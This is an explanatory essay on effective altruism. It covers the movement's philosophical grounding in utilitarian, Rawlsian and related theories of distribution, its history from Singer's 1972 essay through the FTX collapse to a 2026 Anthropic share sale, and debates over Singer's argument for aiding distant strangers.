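# Effective altruism and its philosophical foundations in utilitarian and Rawlsian ethics

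## The movement and the moral theories it is compared with

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then act on what they find. Suppose a donor with that aim has $5,500. The donor could buy insecticide-treated bednets to protect children from malaria. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own current introduction, puts the average cost of saving a child's life this way at about that sum. The donor could instead fund a programme for the very poorest. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and for any one of them $5,500 is more than five years' income. A third option is to fund research to prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. That gift would very probably change nothing, but MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, point out that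 the Earth could hold about ten million billion people over the next billion years. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion adds a thousand lives in expectation, meaning as an average weighted by probability.

Two donors could agree on all of these numbers and still rank the options differently because they hold different moral theories. Much of the philosophical debate about effective altruism is over which moral theory, if any, it assumes.

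MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and Pummer describe effective altruism as a project rather than a theory of right and wrong. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now take part. They look for large, neglected problems that extra effort could reduce. This has led them to fund malaria nets, campaign against cages for hens, press for better defences against pandemics and help start research on AI alignment (the problem of getting very capable AI systems to further human values). Among the movement's organisations, GiveWell compares charities for people in extreme poverty by the additional benefit each additional dollar brings, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice. *Effective altruism in depth* lists four principles behind the movement: sensitivity to how much good an action does, impartiality, openness to evidence, and recognition that money spent on one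 thing can't be spent on another. None of these is a moral theory, but the first two look much like parts of utilitarianism, so it helps to consider those parts separately.

### Utilitarianism in four parts

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, divides the view into four components, and a person can accept some and reject others.

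Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. For a consequentialist, breaking a promise is wrong only when it makes things worse, as it usually does. Deontologists hold that morality contains rules, such as those against lying or stealing, whose force does not come from the results of following them.

Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off individuals are in it. Someone who thinks that a rare species or a landscape has value even if it never benefits anyone is not a welfarist. *Types of Utilitarianism* also classifies people who think inequality is bad in itself as non-welfarists, but this depends on how strictly one reads the definition, because a gap in wellbeing between two people is a fact about how well off they are.

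Impartiality means counting equal changes in anyone's wellbeing equally, whoever and wherever they are. A parent who puts their own child first departs from it. Someone who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to a badly off person also departs from it, though less obviously. MacAskill and Pummer use the word for a weaker requirement. In their example, Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100, and the outcome would be equally good if the same three levels were distributed differently among them. One can accept that and still give priority to whoever is at 1. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but the weaker one is compatible with far more non-utilitarian views.

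The last component is aggregation, which means combining benefits or burdens to different people into a total that can outweigh what is at stake for one person. Utilitarians do this by simple addition. In MacAskill and Pummer's example, sparing someone a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000, so sparing 200,001 people a headache (2,000.01 units) does more good than saving two lives (2,000 units). Many people doubt that any number of headaches could be as bad as even one death.

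Two ideas often held alongside utilitarianism bear directly on the donor's catastrophe research. The first is the total view, which classical utilitarians accept and some other utilitarians reject. On this view, an extra person with a good life adds to total wellbeing just as an improvement to an existing life does, so the loss of all future generations would be an enormous loss. The second is that, when outcomes are uncertain, one should choose the act with the highest expected wellbeing, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is then better than a 50% chance of saving 150, because the expected number of lives saved is 100 rather than 75.

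### Rawls's two principles

The American philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known modern rival to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and revised it for thirty years. His theory has a narrower subject than utilitarianism, because he sought principles for what he called the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions. A utilitarian applies one principle to private acts, constitutions and international relations, but Rawls thought that different subjects need different principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains.

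To find the right principles of justice for a society, Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose those principles without knowing their own place in the society. They have general knowledge of psychology, economics and the other sciences, but they do not know their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, or what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this "veil of ignorance" as keeping them from favouring themselves. Rawls argued that people choosing from a list of the main conceptions of justice would pick his two principles. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to argue for utilitarianism.

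In Rawls's final wording, slightly simplified, the principles are these:

1. Everyone has the same right to a fully adequate set of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same set for everyone else.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. This last condition is the difference principle.

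Rawls ranks the basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle last, and a gain under a lower-ranked principle cannot justify a loss under a higher one. A government could not, for example, exempt college students from conscription on the ground that educated civilians make the economy grow faster. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it have equal prospects, whatever class they come from. Gilabert (2015) notes in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* that the strict ranking holds only in reasonably favourable conditions, and that Rawls allowed that a principle guaranteeing basic needs might come before both of the others, because people need a minimum before liberties are of any use to them.

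The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies, each with a poor, a middle and a rich group. In the first, every group has an average income of 10,000. The three groups average 12,000, 30,000 and 80,000 in the second economy, 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 in the third, and 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 in the fourth. The difference principle favours the third, where the poor group is best off. The third economy is much less equal than the first and, if the groups are of equal size, produces less than half the total income of the fourth.

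Income here stands in for all of what Rawls called primary goods, things citizens need whatever their aims in life: rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Rawls compared people by their shares of these goods rather than by their wellbeing.

### Contractualism, equality, priority and sufficiency

The contractualism that concerns effective altruism is the theory of another Harvard philosopher, T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People know who they are, since the theory uses no veil of ignorance. Each person has a claim, meaning a moral reason to be helped, whose strength depends mainly on what that person stands to gain or lose. Contractualists compare these claims one person at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's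 *Contractualism* stresses that Scanlon meant to cover only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to one another.

Telic egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Parfit named the view in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture that shaped most later work on the subject. Most telic egalitarians also think it is better if people are better off, and they weigh the two considerations against each other.

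Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This priority depends on how badly off someone is, not on whether others have more, so a prioritarian would care just as much about an unhappy person who was the last on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* gives a formal version that applies a function to each person's lifetime wellbeing and adds up the results. The function always rises with wellbeing, but ever more slowly.

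Sufficientarianism holds that what matters is that people have enough. On this view, a person's needs are morally urgent below some threshold, and further gains above it matter much less or not at all. Its defenders disagree about where the threshold lies and what to do when not everybody can reach it.

### Two people and three policies

An example shows how these views differ. A government must choose among three policies, each of which will leave two people at known levels of wellbeing.

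| Wellbeing of the two people | Sum | Gap | Level of the worse off | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 6.32 |
| (4, 18) | 22 | 14 | 4 | 6.24 |
| (9, 12) | 21 | 3 | 9 | 6.46 |

The numbers in the example must measure wellbeing, not money. Parfit specifies that a rise from 9 to 10 is as large a benefit as a rise from 99 to 100. An extra hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, so utilitarians already have a good reason to send money to the poor. The figures already include that effect, so any further preference for the worse off needs a different justification.

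If each pair of numbers represents two people's wellbeing, a utilitarian chooses (4, 18), which has the largest sum. Someone who cares only about equality chooses (10, 10), and so does someone who considers only the worst off. Rawls's difference principle also gives priority to the worst off, but he proposed it for groups living under a society's institutions and their shares of primary goods, not for the wellbeing of any two people.

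Adler explains in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* that utilitarians add up people's wellbeing numbers, while prioritarians transform the numbers before adding them. The square root is a convenient transformation. Moving two people's wellbeing from (4, 18) to (9, 12) gives the worse-off person 5 units and takes 6 from the other, so the sum falls. But the sum of the square roots rises, because the first person's goes from 2 to 3, a gain of 1, while the other's falls from about 4.24 to 3.46, a loss of 0.78. Moving on to (10, 10) would lower the sum of the square roots, because the worse-off person would gain 0.16 and the other would lose 0.30. So a prioritarian who uses the square root ranks (9, 12) highest of the three.

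A prioritarian who used a much gentler curve, such as raising each number to the power 0.9, would agree with the utilitarian and choose (4, 18), while one who used an extremely steep curve would choose (10, 10). "Priority to the worse off" therefore names a family of views that differ in how much priority they give.

A sufficientarian's choice of policy depends on the threshold for having enough. If the threshold is 10, only (10, 10) gives both people enough. If it is 9, (9, 12) does too. If it is 12, no policy gives both people enough, and a sufficientarian has to decide whether to count the people who reach the threshold or add up the shortfalls. On the first measure, (4, 18) and (9, 12) tie with one person each. On the second, (9, 12) is best, with a total shortfall of 3, compared with 4 for (10, 10) and 8 for (4, 18).

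### Better outcomes and what people owe each other

The table has no column for contractualism because Scanlon's theory does not rank outcomes. Suppose one policy assigns a burden by lottery and another assigns an equal burden by race. The resulting levels of wellbeing might be identical, but a person burdened because of race can object that the policy fails to respect them as a person, an objection that the loser of a fair lottery does not have. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle therefore depends on more than how well off everyone ends up.

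Most of the other views do rank outcomes, but ranking one outcome as better does not imply a duty to bring it about. Parfit describes a case in which a natural process is about to kill many people, and the only way to save them is to kill one person as a means. Many people believe that the deaths of the many would be the worse outcome, but that we ought not to kill the one person. These beliefs are consistent because the first is about how good the outcomes are and the second is about what one person may do to another.

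Utilitarianism answers both questions. Welfarism, impartiality and aggregation together rank outcomes, and consequentialism turns that ranking into a theory of right action. Telic egalitarians and prioritarians rank outcomes differently and can either accept or reject consequentialism. A prioritarian may hold that the right act is always the one with the best outcome by prioritarian standards, or that outcomes are one consideration among several, alongside rules against harming or deceiving people.

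Egalitarians divide along the same line. If a child is born with a painful illness that nobody caused, could have prevented or can now relieve, a telic egalitarian thinks it bad that the child is worse off than others. What Parfit calls a deontic egalitarian objects to inequality only when it is unjust, and thinks injustice requires that somebody has acted wrongly, so would consider the illness a misfortune but not an injustice.

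The donor with $5,500 also faces both questions. The first is which gift would make the world go best. A calculation of expected lives is at least the right kind of answer to that question, even if one doubts the figures. The second is whether the donor owes help to anyone in particular: a child who will catch malaria without a net, a family living on $3 a day, or people who will exist only if humanity survives. The donor could be quite sure that the research has the highest expected value and still not know whether the child has a stronger claim.

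## How effective altruism came about, from 1972 to 2026

In November 1971 Peter Singer, a 25-year-old philosophy lecturer at Oxford, was writing about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argued that people in rich countries could prevent much of this suffering and ought to give far more than they did. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* also came out in 1971. Rawls asked what institutions a society should have, and for decades most academic political philosophers worked on that question. Effective altruism grew out of Singer's question of what one person with money to spare should do for people far away.

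### Why political philosophers followed Rawls

The historian Katrina Forrester attributes Rawls's success partly to "lucky timing". Her book *In the Shadow of Justice* (2019) follows a small circle of philosophers, most of them at Harvard, Princeton and Oxford. In her reply to four reviewers of the book, part of Moyn, Battistoni and colleagues' symposium *Roundtable XXI-24* (2020), she argues that Rawls developed his theory in the 1950s, when American liberals assumed that a society could agree on its basic rules. Critics attacked all the standard works of that liberalism in the 1960s, but they did not attack Rawls's book because he had not yet published it. Enough people had read drafts to make its publication an event, and it gave liberals a new basis for agreement just after they had lost the old one.

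From then on, Rawls's influence reinforced itself. Forrester wrote in the Boston Review, as quoted in UnHerd, that ease with Rawls's ideas became "the price of admission" to the field's elite institutions. Finlayson adds in *Rules of the Game* that many philosophers came to assume that their job was to find principles for the basic structure of a liberal society. They approached topics from abortion to international relations by asking what people behind a veil of ignorance would choose, and had less to say about power or history.

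Alyssa Battistoni, one of the four reviewers, objects that Forrester assumes Harvard and Oxford could set the agenda for everyone else, when a historian should explain why they could. Forrester accepts the point and also grants that Rawls may have dominated only a few elite universities. The narrower claim is enough for the history of effective altruism, because the movement's founding philosophers trained at such universities.

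Philosophers continued to discuss Singer's question in another part of their field. Forrester describes a "philosophy of public affairs", a style of quick response to current events that philosophers developed during the Vietnam War, alongside the slower work of building abstract theories. Singer's essay appeared in the first volume of the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Rawls's followers also wrote about individuals. According to a review of Forrester's book in The Philosopher, liberal philosophers who turned to global justice stressed the duties of individuals in rich countries and paid less attention to the world economy. Another review, *Specter of Liberal Egalitarianism*, describes a similar split, in which politics was a matter of institutions and distribution, while political action was a matter of individual responsibility. So the two agendas overlapped more than a simple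 contrast between Rawls and Singer suggests.

Rawls himself gave donors little guidance. In *Outsiders*, Singer complained that Rawls wanted rich nations to help poor ones meet their citizens' basic needs only as part of helping them build liberal or decent institutions. Tens of millions of people would probably die of hunger or preventable illness before those institutions existed, and Rawls did not discuss them.

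### From an essay to a set of organisations

Derek Parfit and Peter Unger continued the argument between the 1970s and the movement's founding. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore very small benefits to very large numbers of people. He also argued that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also end all future history. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Unger took up Singer's case for helping strangers. He used dozens of invented rescue scenarios to argue that most people's relaxed attitude to charity appeals comes from psychological distortion rather than their own moral values. He gave Unicef's postal address on the opening page so that readers could send a cheque.

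In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two hedge-fund analysts, founded GiveWell to research what charities achieved with donations, after being unable to find this out themselves. In Oxford in 2009, Toby Ord, whose doctorate Parfit had co-supervised, and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least 10% of their income for life. MacAskill had first read Singer's famine essay at eighteen, as a student at Cambridge, according to *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), a magazine profile. In 2011 he and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of working hours in a career.

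Singer's 1972 argument gained many followers only after 2009. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) suggests that a change in framing helps explain this. Giving What We Can tried presenting its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and the opportunity framing worked much better. Singer had told people they were doing wrong, while the new organisations mostly invited them to do something worthwhile and could tell them where the money would go. The evidence for MacAskill's explanation is anecdotal, and some of the growth could be due to usable charity research, which became available at the same time.

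By late 2011 the two Oxford groups wanted a shared legal body and a better word for the people involved. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) reproduces an October email in which MacAskill asked colleagues for a name for someone who tries to have a large positive impact, writing that "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks." They tried combining words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism". On 3 December 2011 seventeen people, including Ord, MacAskill and Todd, voted, and the new body became the Centre for Effective Altruism. The name soon spread to people who had never belonged to the Oxford groups.

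### From global poverty to animals and extinction

People who want to do the most good can disagree about who should benefit, and some were already working on causes other than global poverty. Singer had published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and some of his readers thought the treatment of farmed animals was a larger and more neglected problem than human poverty. Another group worried about existential risks, threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study them. In California, the Singularity Institute and the online forum LessWrong concentrated on the danger from advanced AI. Over the following years, these communities began to share members, conferences and funders.

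The movement's largest funders were Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, worked with GiveWell on a project to compare whole causes as well as charities, and the project became a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy. MacAskill reports that by 2019 Good Ventures was giving away more than $200 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Other donors were giving over $90 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities, and more than 3,500 people had taken the 10% pledge. For 2016 alone, he credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children with bednets, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

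Members' stated priorities were changing faster than the movement's spending. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, about 41% of those who ranked causes put global poverty first, and about 16% chose AI. MacAskill treats the survey as only suggestive because anyone who wanted to could answer it. Todd later estimated that donors associated with the movement gave $416 million in 2019. About 44% of that went to global health, 13% to farmed animals, and roughly 10% each to biosecurity and reducing risks from AI.

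The movement's best-known books had moved further from global poverty than its spending had. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was about existential risk, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The headline material of *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* described a movement that had set out to help the global poor and whose followers now "fret about runaway A.I." This was misleading about where the money had gone, but in 2022 a new donor was changing how it was divided among causes.

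### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when MacAskill suggested that he might do the most good by "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the income. He became a trader, then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by early 2022 was one of the richest people in the world under thirty-five. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. Within months the fund had committed more than $100 million, mostly to longtermist projects.

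FTX had secretly passed its customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried's moral views may have played a part. He had long called himself a utilitarian. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's population of happy people, by creating a second Earth, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of lives by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive after ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Few defenders of expected value would accept the game in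 that form, but playing it does follow from the simple rule of maximizing expected value if lives add up without limit.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave more direct evidence. She testified in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried had told her he was a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that framework. But in messages shortly after the collapse, he had told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his public talk about ethics was largely a front. Neither account is fully reliable, because he was facing prosecution and she was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a shorter sentence. Her testimony still suggests that he used utilitarian reasoning to excuse dishonesty, though it is impossible to know whether he would have behaved better without it.

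The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. MacAskill condemned the misuse of customers' money and said the movement's leading writers had always rejected the idea that good ends justify fraud. His claim had some basis. In his 2019 chapter, he had written that effective altruists would clearly not want a duty to maximise the good where that meant violating someone's rights. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky had published an essay arguing that maximising any one thing is dangerous, and that effective altruism works well only because most of its members do not take it to extremes.

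Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned senior figures in the movement, including MacAskill, about his conduct as early as 2018. Effective Ventures, the charity that by then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the FTX estate nearly $27 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

### Funders and institutes after FTX

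The movement also lost two research institutes at Oxford. The university closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after several years in which the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising funds. The Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists developed much of the academic case for longtermism, closed in 2025.

Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The money has gone to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, so aid to people in poverty remained a large part of the funding long after journalists had begun saying the movement had moved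 away from it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

### Politics and the Anthropic flotation

Effective altruism returned to the news in the autumn of 2026 through its connections with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) identifies this post as the start of an open conflict between the movement and the Trump administration. In September a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's political advisers accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and future people over the living. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive,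 Dario Amodei, as one of the people who had built the movement's network. Each of these charges objects to a principle that effective altruists openly defend, that wellbeing should be given weight regardless of nationality, species or date of birth.

Amodei says he is not a member. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said of effective altruism that she doesn't "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, has called it "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects these denials along with the memo's accusations. Anthropic does have ties to the movement, though. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and FTX put about $500 million into the company before it collapsed. These ties don't make anyone a member,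 and the movement has no membership list to check.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the charitable promises that depend on those shares. At $83 a share, the promises are worth roughly the following sums.

| Source of the money | Approximate value at $83 a share | What stands between the promise and a charity |
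|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has transferred the shares but has no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| The company's match of employees' pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable; founders cannot sell some shares for up to a year |

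The company matches long-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one. Each founder has pledged 80% of their personal stake. The value of all these commitments depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, October 2026) used the price from the last private funding round and arrived at a figure almost a third lower than the founders' $112 billion. Some employees' shares will also go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts later and have no legal deadline for paying out.

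A tenth of the founders' pledges would exceed all the money Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. But the founders have not decided who will receive their money, and there are only early signs of where it might go. Amodei has explained the pledge mainly as a response to the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. The Public Benefit Fund may support charities or pay particular groups of people directly, possibly including workers affected by AI. The company has separately promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one founder will also give to a government savings scheme for American children. None of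 these would be likely to rank highly in GiveWell's comparisons.

Two critics responded to the flotation by attacking the ideas behind the giving. The philosopher Kathleen Stock thinks utilitarianism makes self-deception easy, because a utilitarian can usually find a way to believe that a self-serving act is for the general good. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, points to effective altruists who justified buying mansions as a way to attract rich donors. Her examples come from the movement's past. Most of Anthropic's employees could not yet have spent their new wealth, because they were not free to sell most of their shares.

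In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, the development economist Scharpf (2026) argues that technology donors take credit for other people's work and use promises of future giving to excuse reckless ways of making money. She points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism had a name, and that GiveWell and similar groups relied heavily on their results. She is right about the history of the movement's work on global health, but that history covers much less of its work on farmed animals or extinction. No one can run a randomised trial on the probability of human extinction, so a donor comparing research on preventing it with bednets has to rely on theoretical models and moral argument as well as development economists' measurements.

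## Singer's argument for helping strangers, and whether it needs utilitarianism

Many effective altruists began with Singer's argument in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which has three premises. Singer assumes the first, that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad. He gives two versions of the second, a principle about when people must act.

- **Strong version:** we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
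- **Moderate version:** we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

The third premise is the factual claim that people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief organisations, and that much of what they would give up matters far less. It follows that it is wrong for them not to give.

Singer illustrates the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a child's death. Both versions of the principle apply regardless of how far away the child is or how many other people could help. Singer rejects the argument that nobody need give more than £5 because £5 from everybody in similar circumstances would be enough for the refugees in Bengal. That would be true if everybody gave £5, but when he was writing, donors and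 governments had given about £65 million of the estimated £464 million needed to keep the refugees alive for a year.

On the strong version, people must keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. Singer thinks this version is correct, but he offers the moderate one to show that even a principle few would deny has radical results. For example, it rules out buying new clothes just to look well dressed. Singer considers giving that money to famine relief a duty, though most people regard it as generosity.

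### How the principle differs from utilitarianism

Neither version requires anyone to maximize total wellbeing. Both concern preventing bad things, so they don't require anyone to make comfortable people happier, as utilitarianism does whenever that would raise the total. The strong version also counts doing something wrong in itself as a possible sacrifice, so a person who thinks theft is seriously wrong can accept this version without having to steal for famine relief. The argument also doesn't depend on adding up different people's gains and losses, because a donor can compare one child's death with the cost of one gift, then do the same for the next child.

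In practice the strong version comes close to utilitarianism. Singer accepts that it would require us to work full time to relieve preventable suffering, because there is so much of it. But a person can reach that conclusion without being a utilitarian, so objections to utilitarianism do not necessarily defeat it. McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, complains that critics of effective altruism repeat Bernard Williams's objections to utilitarianism from the 1970s and leave the arguments of Singer and Peter Unger unanswered.

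One of Williams's objections does apply to any very demanding morality. He thought that people who had to treat their own projects and attachments as no more important than anyone else's would lose much of what makes life worth living. McMahan replies that if having one's own life to lead excuses failing to save a stranger, it should also excuse killing one when that would serve one's projects equally well. But this doesn't follow if the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, as many people think. The sacrifice involved could then excuse a failure to save without excusing a killing.

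Cullity (1994), in *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness*, doubts that Singer's principle is as neutral as it looks, since some philosophers deny that an act is ever wrong because its results are bad from an impartial point of view. Cullity therefore starts from what decent people treat as a reason. When a kind person can help someone whose life is in danger, that is reason enough for them to act, unless something counts against it. Failing to help when it would take little sacrifice is also unjust, because it gives unreasonable weight to one's own interests. Cullity concludes that failing to give to aid agencies is wrong in the same way as leaving the child in the pond, provided that the agencies do save lives and no other good excuse applies.

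### Whether distance matters

Most people feel more obliged to save a child drowning in front of them than a child starving abroad. Unger thought these reactions were unreliable. In one of his cases, a driver refuses to take an injured man to hospital because the blood would ruin his car's leather seats, and the man loses a leg. Most people condemn the driver, though the repair would have cost more than $5,000. They are much more forgiving of someone who throws away a Unicef appeal for $100, even when the money would have saved more than thirty children. Unger then changed the driver's case so that the injured man was miles away and called for help by radio, and he judged the refusal just as harshly.

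Frances Kamm objected that a fair test has to hold everything except distance constant. In her matched cases, a traveller abroad can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that starts a rescue. The pond is beside the traveller in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm judges that the traveller has a stronger duty to the nearby child.

Cullity examines how accepted excuses for not helping work, which is a better way to settle the matter than collecting more reactions. Danger to my own life excuses me because I can care about a stranger and still care more about surviving. A tired torturer's need for a massage gives me no reason to help him, because nobody who cared about his victims would do it. Distance neither removes the reason to help, since a faraway child has as much to lose, nor outweighs it, since helping is no greater a burden. Cullity grants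 that ignoring a nearby drowning child shows deeper indifference, and so may be worse. Even if Kamm is right, it follows only that the duty to the nearby child is stronger, and the weaker duty to a distant child could still matter more than a new coat.

### Whether the duty ever runs out

Someone who pulls a child from a pond can usually go home afterward, but a donor who has paid to save one child could always pay to save another. Suppose that someone may decline to save a child if it would cost them $50,000, and that donating about $5,500 for bednets saves a life. After nine gifts, the donor has spent $49,500. If the earlier gifts count toward the limit, the donor may stop, because a tenth would bring the total above $50,000. If they don't count, the donor must weigh the tenth child's life against only $5,500, though that amount matters a little more to the donor now that they are poorer.

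In his 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity describes the second way of reckoning as iterative. It leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand, which requires a person to keep giving until there are no more lives to save, or until a fair share of the cost of saving one more would be a large enough sacrifice to excuse refusing. This demand is hard to resist because the tenth child needs help just as much as the first did. In a review of the book, Brand-Ballard describes how Cullity also rejects Liam Murphy's proposal that each rich person owes only a fair share of the total burden. When most people don't give, those who do have to divide the remaining work among themselves, and their shares rise again.

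Cullity nevertheless thinks the Extreme Demand undermines itself. A drowning man's friendships and projects are part of the reason to save him, but the Extreme Demand makes it wrong to give such things much room in one's life. Cullity holds that nobody has to help a person get what it would be wrong for that person to have. For example, we don't owe a gangster help with a jammed gun. So if the Extreme Demand were true, it would remove part of the reason for rescue on which the argument depends.

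Brand-Ballard replies with an analogy in which someone drops a bag of diamonds in a river. If most of the diamonds are stolen but a few belong to that person, those few still give a passer-by some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. Similarly, a man who ought to give more away still has an interest in his friendships, and letting him drown would not make anyone more generous. This reply seems right, so the Extreme Demand still applies unless something else limits it.

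The obvious candidate for a limit on the duty to help is each person's entitlement to live their own life. Koltonski accepts the entitlement but denies that it limits the duty. He argues that affluent people are also wronged when desperate need is widespread, because it creates a duty large enough to crowd out everything else in their lives. This explains why the duty seems unfair to donors, but it doesn't permit them to stop giving. Under Cullity's own limit, people would still have to give more than most do. The abstract of his chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes the view as "not puritanical" but "still demanding".

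### Whether giving prevents the harm

Unlike rescuing a child from a pond, aid may change how a country is governed. The economist Angus Deaton and others argue that charities can sustain a dictatorship by providing services that the government should provide, which contains discontent and lets the regime spend its own money on soldiers. McMahan, who found the philosophers' criticisms unpersuasive, thinks effective altruists should take this objection seriously. The philosopher Larry Temkin, who had supported aid charities for decades, came to share such doubts in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022).

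In 1972 the common practical objection to Singer's argument was that saving people from famine would only postpone starvation while populations kept growing. He answered that anyone who believed this should fund population control instead. A similar answer works against Deaton in many cases. If food aid props up a dictator, a donor can pay for malaria research or political campaigning instead. Deaton's evidence would refute the argument completely only if it showed that nothing an ordinary donor could fund does more good than harm, and evidence against some kinds of aid is far from showing that.

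Temkin also argues that people who each do the most good they can may together produce a worse outcome. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, reply that his argument is more controversial than it looks, partly because of what it implies about impartiality. Poor coordination can cause a simpler version of the problem. Suppose two donors could each save 10 people by buying food, or together save 100 by funding a water system that needs both gifts. If each expects the other to buy food, each does the most good by buying food too, and they save only 20 people in total. They can avoid this by planning together, which is one reason for donors to pool their money.

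### What Rawls, Scanlon and Kant accept

Three of the best-known non-utilitarian moral philosophers also accepted a duty to help strangers. The table compares their principles with Singer's.

| Principle | When it calls for help | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Singer, strong version | One can prevent something bad | When more would cost something of comparable moral importance |
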